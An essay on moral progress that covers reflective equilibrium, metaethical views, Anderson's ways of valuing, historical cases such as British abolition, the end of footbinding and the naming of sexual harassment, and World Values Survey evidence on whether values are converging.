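# Moral progress through reflection, and whether greater intelligence would find new ways of valuing

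## What moral progress, reflection and a new way of valuing are

Moral progress is a change in moral beliefs, concepts, practices or motives that is an improvement by a moral standard. European thinkers of the Enlightenment had great hopes for it. Condorcet expected science and political freedom together to improve human life, and Hegel held that history leads inevitably to freedom. World wars and colonial conquest later made such confidence look naive. Philosophers have recently returned to the subject with more modest claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes them as holding that progress is merely possible, happens locally and does not run in a straight line.

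Many philosophers think that longer and better reflection would further improve people's moral views. Some also argue that human ability limits present ethics, so enhanced humans or artificial minds might find values or moral concepts that nobody can now grasp. These ideas are easy to confuse, partly because "progress", "reflection" and "value" can each mean several things.

### Moral change and moral progress

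In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell point out that calling a change progress means claiming both that it happened and that it made things morally better. Historians can settle the first claim. Records show, for example, that European gentlemen stopped fighting duels. Judging whether that was an improvement requires a moral standard, and philosophers disagree about which to use. Peter Singer looks to the widening circle of beings whose interests people take into account. Martha Nussbaum uses a list of ten capabilities, including bodily health and play, that she thinks governments should secure for everyone. In *Moral progress*, a survey of the field, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) prefer a measure with several dimensions, because focusing on one makes people overlook whatever it leaves out.

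Buchanan and Powell start with changes they expect most readers to accept as progress, such as the decline of slavery and of the cruellest punishments, and sort them into types instead of choosing a standard in advance. Critics object that this takes the status quo and a good deal of Eurocentrism for granted. The objection is especially strong when the question is what better minds might discover, because people today cannot list an improvement that they would fail to recognise as one.

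Whether an improvement counts as moral progress also depends on its cause. If a change in the environment happened to wipe out a deadly parasite, the world would be better, but it would be odd to call that moral progress. The emperor Caracalla's decision in 212 to extend Roman citizenship to free men throughout the territories Rome controlled is a harder case. Some historians suspect that he did it for taxes and soldiers. Buchanan and Powell are willing to call this moral progress, but they reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes that come about through people's moral powers (their moral reasoning, concepts and motives) or improve those powers.

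People's conduct can therefore improve without their moral beliefs improving, and vice versa. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen roughly fiftyfold since about 1450. If Norbert Elias and Steven Pinker are right about the causes, stronger states and growing trade gave people selfish reasons to keep the peace, so their conduct could improve even if their moral beliefs didn't change. Many people seem to have taken the rule against killing to heart and applied it to strangers only later. Beliefs can also improve without conduct improving, as when someone reasons her way to the view that factory farming is wrong but keeps buying factory-farmed chicken.

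Buchanan and Powell distinguish ten types of moral progress:

- Better compliance with valid moral norms: people refrain from killing because they think it wrong, where once they only feared punishment.
- Better moral concepts: judgements of responsibility turn on what a wrongdoer knew and intended, and no longer simply on what he caused.
- Better understanding of the virtues: honour comes to mean integrity, where for men it used to mean readiness to avenge an insult.
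- Better moral motivation: sympathy reaches past family and group to suffering beings generally.
- Better moral reasoning: doctors weigh a patient's autonomy as well as the patient's health.
- Proper demoralisation: lending money at interest stops counting as a wrong.
- Proper moralisation: footbinding starts counting as one.
- Better understanding of moral standing and status: people accept that the interests of animals matter in their own right.
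- Better understanding of what morality is: people stop regarding it as a bargain among those who can help or harm one another.
- Better understanding of justice: people accept duties of justice towards those who come after them.

Compliance and motivation concern what people do and what moves them to do it. The remaining types are mostly changes in how people think, the kind of change reflection could bring about directly.

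### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls set out the standard account of moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about cases to each other until they fit, which is a state called reflective equilibrium. Philosophers also use the phrase for the method of reaching that state and for a theory of what justifies a belief (*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?*, a Harvard course handout, 2007). Rawls requires the judgements used in the process to be "considered", meaning that the person making them is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the answer.

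Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives a simple example of a conflict. Someone accepts the principle that lying is always wrong, but also judges that it would not be wrong to lie to save a life. She cannot consistently hold both views, and she is free to revise either. If she is more confident in the judgement, she first revises the principle to make lying wrong except to save a life, and her views are consistent for the moment.

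In a second round, she tries the new principle on a case she had not considered. A surgeon knows that his patient will die without an operation and will refuse it on hearing the risks, so he says that there are none. Both the principle and her original judgement, at least as she worded it, permit this lie. Yet the lie seems wrong to her, and when she asks herself why, she arrives at a small theory that lying is wrong because it takes from people decisions that are theirs to make. The patient has a claim to decide about the operation, while a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding has no comparable claim. This time she narrows the judgement. Saving a life now seems to her to excuse only a lie to someone who would use the truth to kill, and she rewrites the principle to match.

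The first round on its own is close to what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium, which tidies up the opinions a person already has. With her theory of why lying is wrong, she moves towards the wide kind, in which she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from outside ethics. Taken literally, the wide method requires her to consider every principle she might plausibly accept, which nobody can do. Knight treats the method as an ideal that shows how much justification is still missing, and he regards any result as always open to revision.

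If she had kept the principle in the first round and concluded that even the life-saving lie is wrong, her views would have been just as coherent. Different people, or one person at different times, can therefore reach conflicting equilibria. Coherence also does not guarantee that a view is good. Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a judgement is no evidence of its credibility, so a perfectly coherent set of moral beliefs could be a fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include a duty to occasionally kill at random.

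Knight replies that exposure to competing principles and arguments would very probably remove such a judgement. He adds that science offers no guarantee either, since a creationist determined to disregard contrary evidence could study fruit flies by the best procedures and remain a creationist. This seems a fair defence of the method, but it still allows someone to reach equilibrium without making progress. T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's strongest supporters, accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes a passage in which he says that one can grant that a well-informed person has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without granting that the resulting principles are justified.

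### Realism and anti-realism

How that gap could be closed depends on what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, progress in belief means getting closer to those truths, as astronomers did with the planets, and progress in conduct means acting more in line with those truths.

Moral anti-realism, the denial of moral realism, comes in several forms. Some anti-realists are relativists, who hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the attitudes of a person or a culture. Sauer and colleagues report that cultural relativists sometimes conclude that nobody can compare the morals of two societies and that talk of progress makes no sense. A milder relativist can still say that a society improves by its own standards, for instance when it notices that its rule of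 equal treatment has never covered women. Constructivists tie moral truth to what people would accept under some suitable procedure of reasoning, so they see progress as movement towards the outcome of that procedure.

Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes and do not describe facts. An expressivist who says that ending footbinding was progress is endorsing the change, and can do so wholeheartedly and with reasons. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, including the claim that ending footbinding was a moral improvement. They can allow only that later views are more consistent or better informed, or that people like the results more.

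Philip Kitcher's account of moral progress needs no objective values. On his view, morality arose to deal with "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignore one another's interests, and norms progress when they deal with these failures better. Michael Huemer thinks that accounts without objective values cannot explain why so many societies have moved in the same liberal direction so recently. Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster reply that liberal norms spread because they offer people safety and help societies cooperate and grow rich. If they are right, a long and steady trend in moral opinion is evidence of what people find attractive, and realists need a separate argument that it reflects the discovery of objective values.

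Using reflective equilibrium does not show which of these views is correct. Some of its defenders are realists who take equilibrium as evidence of moral truth, while Rawls combined it with a form of constructivism and said that the method does not presuppose objective moral truths.

### Ways of valuing

A moral outlook includes the different ways people care about things as well as their beliefs about right and wrong. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. For example, a concert pianist's agent may simply use her as a source of income, while audiences appreciate her playing, her neighbours respect her and her daughter loves her. These attitudes are not larger and smaller amounts of a single thing. A run of poor concerts gives audiences reason to think less of her playing, but it gives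 her daughter no reason to love her less. Respecting her means that the neighbours should not read her letters, even if they are tempted to out of fondness or worry.

A way of valuing is a distinct pattern of caring about something. Piper (1996), reviewing Anderson's book in *Making Sense of Value*, explains that for Anderson each pattern has its own standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. Piper gives the example of parents who feel proud when their children do well but only mild regret when the children are in danger. Such parents would not count as loving their children. The standards also determine when it makes sense to value something. A woman may cherish an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her, but if the friend becomes an enemy, it makes sense for her to stop cherishing it.

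Anderson adds the stronger condition that a person can value something in a particular way only within a society that has norms for expressing that way of valuing, so that others can recognise what the person is doing. Piper finds this much too strong, because it rules out people who feel deeply but express it clumsily, and makes it hard to see how original forms of expression could arise. Anderson herself says that when a society lacks norms for valuations its members endorse on reflection, the rational course is to "invent and institute such norms". Piper replies that the valuations must then exist before the norms do.

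Piper's argument seems stronger than Anderson's, and this matters for what a more intelligent mind could do. If Anderson's condition held, a lone thinker, however clever, could not begin to value things in a new way until a community had developed norms for doing so. If Piper is right, the new attitude can come before the norms, though other people may at first be unable to make sense of it.

### Three grades of novelty

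The claim that future minds might find "new values" could mean at least three things. The least novel is that they would apply an old value to new cases. People who already thought it wrong to inflict pain for no reason came to see that this was also wrong when done to cats and bears. To see this, they only had to apply their existing idea of cruelty consistently and perhaps learn something about animals.

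A new moral concept goes further, because it lets people identify something they could not previously name or think about clearly. Buchanan and Powell give the examples of sexual harassment and natural rights, the idea that people have certain entitlements whether or not any law recognises them. The boundary with the first grade is not sharp. Michele Moody-Adams holds that moral progress never involves new concepts, only a deeper understanding of concepts people already have. Buchanan and Powell answer that she cannot support this without a test for when two concepts are the same, and that she does not supply one. Anyone who claims that a concept is new needs such a test too.

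A new way of valuing would be more novel again. It would be a pattern of caring with its own standards of feeling and conduct, as different from love and respect as those are from each other. Someone who grasps the concept of a natural right can still rely on the familiar attitude of respect, and on familiar anger at its violation. A new way of valuing would call for attitudes that people do not yet have. None of Buchanan and Powell's ten types describes this. The nearest is better moral motivation, but their example there is ordinary sympathy felt for more beings. (Philosophers also discuss alternative normative concepts, which would do the work of "ought" while applying to different things. That would be novelty in the terms people use to decide what to do, whatever they care about.)

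A change in moral outlook may be a mistake, however small or large the change. Buchanan and Powell mention fetishism, the belief that lifeless objects have human or superhuman powers, which widens the circle of moral concern without being an improvement. A new way of valuing would therefore need scrutiny too.

### Three claims

Evidence from history, psychology, philosophy and AI research bears on three claims: that reflection improves moral views, that human ability limits them, and that more intelligence would find new kinds of value. Support for one of these claims is easily mistaken for support for another.

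Reflection could improve moral views even if human ability set no important limit. People may instead be held back by a lack of time, poor information or a stake in the answer. Slave-owners, for example, had an obvious interest in not examining slavery closely. If such obstacles explain most moral error, ordinary people with enough time and honesty could work out everything worth knowing in ethics, and a more powerful mind would only do so sooner.

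Limited ability could also constrain people's moral views even if there is no new kind of value to find. No one can keep in mind the interests of everyone affected by a tax change, or check a large body of moral beliefs for hidden conflicts. A mind that could do these things might reach correct conclusions that no human had reached, while caring about exactly what decent people care about now. Similarly, a machine can multiply two twenty-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads, using the same multiplication that children learn at school.

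To support the third claim, therefore, one would have to show that a more intelligent mind had come to care about things in a way that no combination of love, respect, appreciation and the other known ways of valuing can account for. Showing that it would disagree with people, or even correct them, is not enough. Even a new way of valuing might not be progress, since it could be worse than the old ones.

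## Historical cases of changed moral views

If reflection improves moral views, history should include times when people thought harder about a practice and came to see that it was wrong. Philosophers most often cite the abolition of slavery. Footbinding in China is a useful comparison because it survived centuries of criticism and then disappeared within about a generation. The naming of sexual harassment in the United States is also useful because it gave people a moral concept whose origin historians can date almost to the month.

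### The British slave trade and slavery

Slavery had critics in many societies, and enslaved people often rebelled. But in its notes to an interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports his view that British abolitionists in the eighteenth century were the first to sustain a successful moral campaign against slavery.

In 1742 John Woolman, a young Quaker in New Jersey, wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because his employer told him to. It troubled him, and he spent much of his later life visiting Quaker slaveholders to persuade them that slavery was inconsistent with their religion. In 1758 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business.

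In Britain, the law changed before public opinion did. Lord Mansfield ruled in 1772 that a master could not take James Somerset, an enslaved man who had escaped and been recaptured, out of England by force. Fifteen years later, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. In Asterisk's *Making sense of moral change*, Brown argues that this happened when it did because the American Revolution and its aftermath had changed the political and moral climate. Each side had accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty during the war, and opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to show that they deserved their good opinion of themselves.

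Thomas Clarkson, a member of the committee, went round the ports collecting evidence from sailors. His colleagues printed a diagram of a slave ship with the captives packed in rows, and Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement in 1789. About 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords did not pursue the matter. War with France and the slave revolution in Haiti then made reform look dangerous. The abolitionists recovered in 1806 with a bill that stopped British ships from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. They presented it as a way to hurt the enemy and made little use of humanitarian arguments. Parliament banned the entire British slave trade the next year.

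Slavery itself lasted another generation. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rose in revolt, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. The Reform Act of 1832 then removed many of the planters' allies from the Commons. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, voted £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had owned, and made most of those people work for their former masters as "apprentices" until 1838. Buchanan and Powell call British abolition bloodless, in contrast to the American Civil War, but that description leaves out the revolt and executions in Jamaica.

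Historians have long argued about how far economic interest explains British abolition. Eric Williams claimed in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once West Indian sugar mattered less to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, which makes a simple economic explanation of the 1807 act hard to sustain. Economic interest did shape the terms of emancipation, as the payment to slave owners shows. In *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) looked for lessons for campaigners against animal farming. They advise concentrating on institutions, and they examine when partial reforms help to end a practice altogether. The 1806 bill seems a good example of such a reform.

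### Footbinding in China

For centuries Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, usually starting when the girls were between five and seven. They bent the smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly for years, so that it stayed a few inches long. People knew that this was painful, and the thirteenth-century scholar Che Ruoshui complained that small children who had done nothing wrong suffered endlessly for no purpose he could see. Neither awareness of the pain nor the law was enough to end the practice. The Manchu emperors, whose own people did not bind feet, banned it in the 1660s but gave up within a few years.

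John Macgowan, a missionary in Xiamen, founded a society against footbinding in the mid-1870s, and Chinese reformers founded larger ones in the 1890s. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei asked the emperor for a ban. He wrote about the girls' suffering and national weakness, and said that nothing made foreigners laugh at China more, which was a painful point because China had just lost a war to Japan. The Empress Dowager Cixi issued an edict against footbinding in 1902, and the new republic banned it in 1912. Sidney Gamble's survey of Ding county, south-west of Beijing, found bound feet among 99 per cent of the women born before 1890 and among none of those born after 1919.

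Gerry Mackie, a political scientist, explained in 1996 why footbinding lasted and why it ended so quickly. Families bound their daughters' feet because other families wanted brides with bound feet. A mother who thought the custom cruel would still have harmed her daughter's marriage prospects by giving it up alone. Reform societies therefore asked members to promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women whose feet were bound. Once enough families in a district had joined, a girl with natural feet could find a husband, and the reason for binding disappeared.

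In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a more economic explanation, drawing on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly women. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that parents lost a reason for it when factory yarn made the work worthless. The two explanations are compatible, and Mackie's may fit best where the societies were active. New moral insight plays little part in either. The campaign also harmed older women, whom officials inspected and fined for feet that nobody could repair.

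### Sexual harassment

Carmita Wood worked in an office at Cornell University, where a senior physicist repeatedly groped her. She developed physical symptoms from the strain, asked for a transfer, did not get one and resigned in 1974. When she claimed unemployment benefits, she had to state why she had left, but she had no accepted term for what had happened. Officials decided that her reasons were personal and rejected her claim.

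Wood sought help from Lin Farley, who was teaching a course at Cornell about women and work and had already noticed that nearly all the women in her class had stories of this kind. Farley, Wood and others decided to hold a public meeting. In the spring of 1975, while working out what to put on the posters, they settled on "sexual harassment" because they wanted a phrase that would cover subtle as well as crude behaviour. About 275 women came to the meeting in Ithaca that May.

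Federal law had forbidden employers to discriminate because of sex since 1964, but judges at first did not see how it applied to sexual harassment. An Arizona court ruled in 1975 that a supervisor's advances expressed only his "personal proclivity". The following year a court in Washington accepted that punishing a woman for refusing her supervisor could be sex discrimination. Catharine MacKinnon's *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* (1979) argued at length that, legally, such treatment happened to women because they were women and kept them in a lower position at work. Federal guidelines followed in 1980, and in 1986 the Supreme Court agreed that harassment could be illegal even if the victim lost no pay or promotion. Several of the women who brought the early cases were Black, and the law on racial discrimination gave their lawyers a model.

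### Six accounts of why moral views change

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer offers an explanation of moral progress as well as a measure of it. He argues that people who justify their conduct to others in their group have to give reasons the others could accept, and "it benefits me" is not such a reason. Once they accept reasons of that kind, they find it hard to justify applying them only within the group. Singer compares reasoning to stepping on an escalator without knowing where it leads. Woolman's life seems to fit this account, as does the abolitionists' emblem of a kneeling African who asks whether he is not a man and a brother.

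But the account does little to explain the timing, since Christians had believed for centuries that all people were children of one God. It fits footbinding even less well, because mothers already cared deeply about their daughters, and binding their feet was meant partly for the girls' own good.

Michele Moody-Adams can better explain why abolition started slowly. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she argues that people in slaveholding societies often chose not to know what they could easily have found out. Clarkson's method fits this explanation, because he presented facts to people who already had a concept of cruelty. Sexual harassment, which Sauer and colleagues also count as a new concept, is a harder case for her view that moral progress only deepens old concepts. Moody-Adams could answer that the women in Ithaca already understood coercion, humiliation and unfairness, and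 that MacKinnon only applied the existing idea of discrimination.

Both descriptions seem partly right, because the concept was new but its materials were old.

 

A typist in 1950 would have understood a plain definition of sexual harassment, but she lacked a shared term for it, other women to compare experiences with, and officials who would take a complaint seriously. The attitudes behind the term, anger at mistreatment and respect for a person's say over her own body, were also familiar. The case shows that people can acquire a useful moral concept late, but it gives little support to the idea that some concepts are beyond human minds.

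Footbinding and harassment are easy to describe as altruism failures, the problems that Kitcher thinks norms exist to solve. It is less obvious whose problem slavery was, since slave societies could last for centuries while the masters saw nothing to solve. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher puts more weight on who takes part in the discussion. He argues that people should test a practice by asking what everyone it affects would accept if they were well informed and tried to understand one another. Equiano's book and the Ithaca meeting are therefore central to his account, which explains well why these changes were improvements but less well why they happened when they did.

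Buchanan and Powell think people extend moral concern to outsiders more easily when safe from violence, disease and scarcity. Britain in 1787 was rich by the standards of the time, which fits. Yet some of the richest and safest people in it were absentee planters, who defended slavery to the end. Buchanan and Powell can explain this with an idea they take from Elizabeth Anderson, that inequality biases the people who gain from it. They cite a letter from an aristocratic grandmother in pre-revolutionary France, who writes tenderly about her family, then mentions with approval that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. Inequality can also seem justified because of its own effects. If a society denies a group education, its members get few chances to show what they can do, and others conclude that they are incapable.

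Footbinding ended during decades of military defeat, foreign occupation and revolution, which shows that moral progress does not always require safety. But Buchanan and Powell make their claim about safety only for the inclusion of outsiders, and a Chinese family's daughters were not outsiders.

Kwame Anthony Appiah observes that good arguments against footbinding existed long before anyone acted on them. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he argues that concern for honour supplied the missing motive, as educated Chinese men came to feel that the custom shamed their country. He finds a similar motive in Britain, where working people joined the campaign against slavery partly because slavery insulted labour, and so insulted them. Agnes Tam likewise credits the abolitionists with changing what British honour required. Rehren and Blunden quote and criticise that passage in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*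 (2024). In harassment cases, honour discouraged women from complaining because they risked their reputations, and a public meeting helped because so many spoke at once. Appiah recognises that honour has also led men to fight duels and families to kill their daughters. Concern for honour can give people a reason to act on a moral argument, but it does not help them judge whether the argument is good.

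Elizabeth Anderson credits social movements with the main role in changing moral views. One of her lectures, described in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, opens with John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman. Newton was devout while he traded in slaves and had no scruples about it. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade in earnest. Although he examined his conscience regularly, private reflection had not been enough to change his view.

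Movements also try out new ways of living, and people learn from the results. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) studies what happened after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Each society experimented with free labour, and freed people disputed its terms. Many planters expected them to do the same work on the same estates for wages, while many freed people wanted land of their own. Their resistance helped shape how others understood freedom. The Chinese pledge societies also ran an experiment, which showed nervous parents that a daughter with natural feet could marry. Of the six accounts, Anderson's fits all three cases best, but movements also need arguments, and Singer and Moody-Adams better explain where those come from.

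### Huemer's argument from history to moral realism

Some realists think that the history of moral opinion can be evidence of moral truth. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that moral opinion has moved in a liberal direction because liberalism is objectively correct. He uses "liberalism" broadly to mean treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Opinion on slavery, torture, war, colonial conquest and votes for women has moved in this direction over several centuries and in almost every part of the world.

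Huemer supports his explanation by arguing that the alternatives are weak. Genes cannot explain the change because it happened too fast, as with the decline of American racism in the 1960s. Random cultural drift would not have moved so many opinions in one direction for so long. Each change could have a separate explanation, such as slavery being better suited to farming than to industry. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence that slavery became unprofitable just as other causes made torture less attractive and democracy more attractive.

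He also has to explain how the injustice of slavery could contribute to its abolition, since he does not think that moral facts cause anything. He answers that people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours notice some of their society's errors, though seldom all of them, because it is hard to move far from what everyone around them believes. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so opinion shifts a little, and the next generation can notice a few more errors. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate in this way, and people tend to abolish what they believe to be seriously unjust, then the injustice of slavery made its abolition likely.

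Realists who identify moral facts with natural facts can explain more directly how moral facts cause social change. Suppose a practice's injustice is the damage it does to the well-being of the people living under it, judged impartially. Such damage causes resentment and revolt, so injustice can directly cause its own removal. This makes the causal explanation easy to believe, but it weakens the argument for realism, because an anti-realist can accept everything it says about harm and revolt and deny only that the harm is an objective moral fact.

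The three cases fit the direction that Huemer describes better than they fit his mechanism. People who argued against footbinding had the better case for centuries, without success. More seriously, his argument from coincidence works best if many societies reached liberal views independently, and they often did not. Britain used its navy and treaties to make other countries give up the slave trade, and Chinese reformers were responding to foreign opinion. The forty-nine countries that Huemer charts as abolishing slavery may therefore provide far fewer than forty-nine independent pieces of evidence. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that anti-realism explains the historical record better than realism does, and Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, also rejects realist explanations of progress.

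### Whether past progress is a guide to the future

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), accept that opinion on slavery, democracy and the position of women has improved, but doubt that this gives much reason to expect people to arrive at the right moral views in future. One reason is that modern people got their values from the same history they are assessing, so they naturally find that it led to better values, just as slaveholders would have if they had won.

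Moral views might also have developed differently. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Brown's work on abolition supports this worry. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several lasting movements to have started independently, but he finds only one. This is suggestive mainly because no lasting movement started for so long before 1787. The absence of others afterwards is weak evidence, since one success would have made later independent movements unnecessary.

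Even if the trend had a deeper cause, that cause might not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal societies may have spread because they did well economically, or because countries that trade gain from holding similar views. An economy that no longer needed human labour might reward quite different values. They add that people tend to overlook what has got worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

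Their last objection may matter most for what reflection still has to achieve. Enslaved people revolted and wrote books, and women organised, but chickens cannot protest in these ways, and people who will never exist cannot complain that nobody created them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine digital minds designed to enjoy servitude, which might be wrong even though no one involved would protest.

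Huemer responds to the objection that people judge the past by values they inherited from it. Most people believe that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because experts in their society say so. In most earlier societies, trusting the experts would have led them to a false answer. Huemer thinks people today still know the Earth's age, because their society reached its answer by a reliable method. He says the same of the belief that slavery is wrong, which people learned from their culture but which a reliable process of criticism and reform produced. A realist can extend this reply to the objection that moral views could have developed differently, since the Earth would be the same age even if modern science had never developed.

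The comparison with geology helps, but it assumes much of what needs showing. Geologists can check a date by several independent methods, and they agree about what would count as an error. Huemer's evidence that moral reform is reliable is mostly that it has produced liberal results. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this circularity by judging the process of change rather than its result. If people changed their norms after reducing their biases or learning from experiments in living, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. Abolition does well on this test because Parliament heard evidence previously concealed by the planters' allies. The end of footbinding has a more mixed record, since it came partly from embarrassment before foreigners, which taught people nothing about the practice itself. Someone still has to decide what counts as a bias,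 but people who disagree about the result can often agree on points of procedure, such as not relying on slaveholders alone for testimony about slavery.

Realists can also point to reforms that helped victims who could not speak for themselves. The girls whose feet were bound were too young to organise, and other people ended the practice. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. But Chinese parents lost little by giving up foot-binding once their neighbours had done so too, and the 1822 law still let farmers kill their animals for food. These cases give much less reason to expect progress where victims cannot speak for themselves and others benefit greatly from ignoring them.

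### What case studies can show about reflection

In *A Better Ape* (2022), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell use abolition and the growth of gender equality to argue that reasoning drives moral progress. On their account, people dislike treating like cases differently. When they learn more about a despised group, they notice they have no good reason to treat its members worse, and many change their minds. Rehren and Blunden examine what it would take to establish that reasoning drives moral progress and conclude that nobody has done so.

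Part of the problem is that historians mostly observe whole populations, while reasoning happens in individuals. Even if knowledge about Africans and opposition to slavery both grew in Britain between 1770 and 1810, the people who learned more might not have been the people who changed their minds. It is often unclear whether people learned more or only had more opportunity to learn. The internet, for example, gave people far better access to science, but average scientific knowledge hardly rose.

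The order of events matters too. Someone may meet members of another group and lose a prejudice, or lose the prejudice first and then seek their company. A famous speech may persuade the public, or the speaker may be joining a cause that is already winning. A third factor can also produce both changes. Rising prosperity might give people more time to read about distant suffering and make them more willing to care about it, even if the reading didn't make them care more. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, and no such studies existed in 1790. Modern surveys of values usually question new people each time, so they solve only part of the problem.

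Case studies are better for ruling claims out than for proving them. Footbinding shows that a sound, widely heard argument can fail for centuries. In a smaller example, which the forum post *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* takes from Singer, Jeremy Bentham wrote essays against laws that made sodomy a crime but never published them because he feared the reaction. The post concludes that moral philosophy and moral progress are "totally decoupled". A commenter replies that the examples show only a loose connection, and that ideas may still influence which of the economically possible changes people make. The reply seems right, since Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 even though sugar was still profitable.

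Close study can also sometimes establish the order of events. Farley and her colleagues chose the phrase "sexual harassment" in 1975, before the federal guidelines and the Supreme Court's decision, so those legal changes cannot have produced the concept. Woolman's journal shows that he objected before there was any movement he could have been following, though he may have been sincere and still mistaken about what moved him.

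Rehren and Blunden criticise the claim that reasoning changes a society's views by changing most people's minds one at a time. They distinguish this from an indirect effect, in which reasoning persuades a few people and their view then spreads through law, prestige or the wish to conform. The three cases fit the indirect version well. A few Quakers, scholars or office workers thought a practice through, and their conclusion spread through organisation, pride and legislation to people who had not done so.

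None of these changes depended on people becoming more intelligent. Che Ruoshui saw what was wrong with footbinding in the thirteenth century, and sailors in Bristol could have told anyone who asked what happened on slave ships. The main obstacles were self-interest, custom, fear of standing alone and lack of contact with the victims. These cases support the view that better conditions for reflection would improve moral opinion. They provide little evidence about whether human ability also sets a limit, because the historical record contains only the moral improvements that humans could recognise.

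## Surveys of values and studies of intelligence

Historians have to reconstruct moral opinion from laws, petitions and letters. For recent decades, researchers can use surveys, which show how opinion in whole countries is changing. A few studies also measured respondents' intelligence.

### Four decades of the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey is one of the largest of these projects. Since 1981 its interviewers have asked adults in more than 100 countries, in waves several years apart, about matters such as whether divorce can be justified and what children should learn at home. The political scientist Christian Welzel uses some of the answers to measure what he calls emancipative values, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group. According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, he found these values rising in almost every nation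 sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which draws on the five waves between 1981 and 2008, also reports a rise, and an early check of the sixth wave confirmed that the rise was continuing.

This looks like the liberal trend on which Huemer bases his argument for moral realism. But countries can all move in one direction and still grow further apart. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested whether countries' values had diverged, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took the 40 questions on values that interviewers had asked in every wave, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated each country's average. If values were converging, the standard deviation of these averages should have shrunk.

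The spread between countries' answers grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It increased by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. Across all 40 questions the increase was much smaller, about 0.004 per wave on the 0-to-1 scale (a standardised effect of 0.17). Countries have therefore moved far apart on a few questions about tolerance but only slightly on values in general.

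In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the most recent surveys, the figure had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Average acceptance of divorce rose in both countries, but more in Australia (from 0.45 to 0.74) than in Pakistan (from 0.10 to 0.15). Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes per head between 2000 and 2020, and acceptance of homosexuality rose in both, from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada. The gap between them widened by half, as Jackson and Medvedev point out, but each country's score also rose by about half, so they did not diverge in proportional terms.

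Divergence of this kind could be temporary. When nearly everyone in every country disapproves of something, national averages are all near the bottom of the scale and cannot differ much. The spread grows when some countries change first, and it would shrink again if the rest followed. Some of the results are consistent with this explanation. Divergence slowed over the period, and in the 33 countries with data for all three decades, it rose between the 1990s and 2000s but not detectably between the 2000s and 2010s.

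Other results suggest a more lasting split. Richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but wealth made no clear difference in Asia or Africa. Neighbouring countries also became more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similar values (again a standardised effect) rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that globalisation and contact between groups are not enough to make values converge. This is a problem for anyone who expects people to agree once they can read one another's books and watch one another's films. It is much weaker evidence about ideal reflection, because the interviewers recorded people's existing views without asking them to reflect first.

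### Changing minds and changing generations

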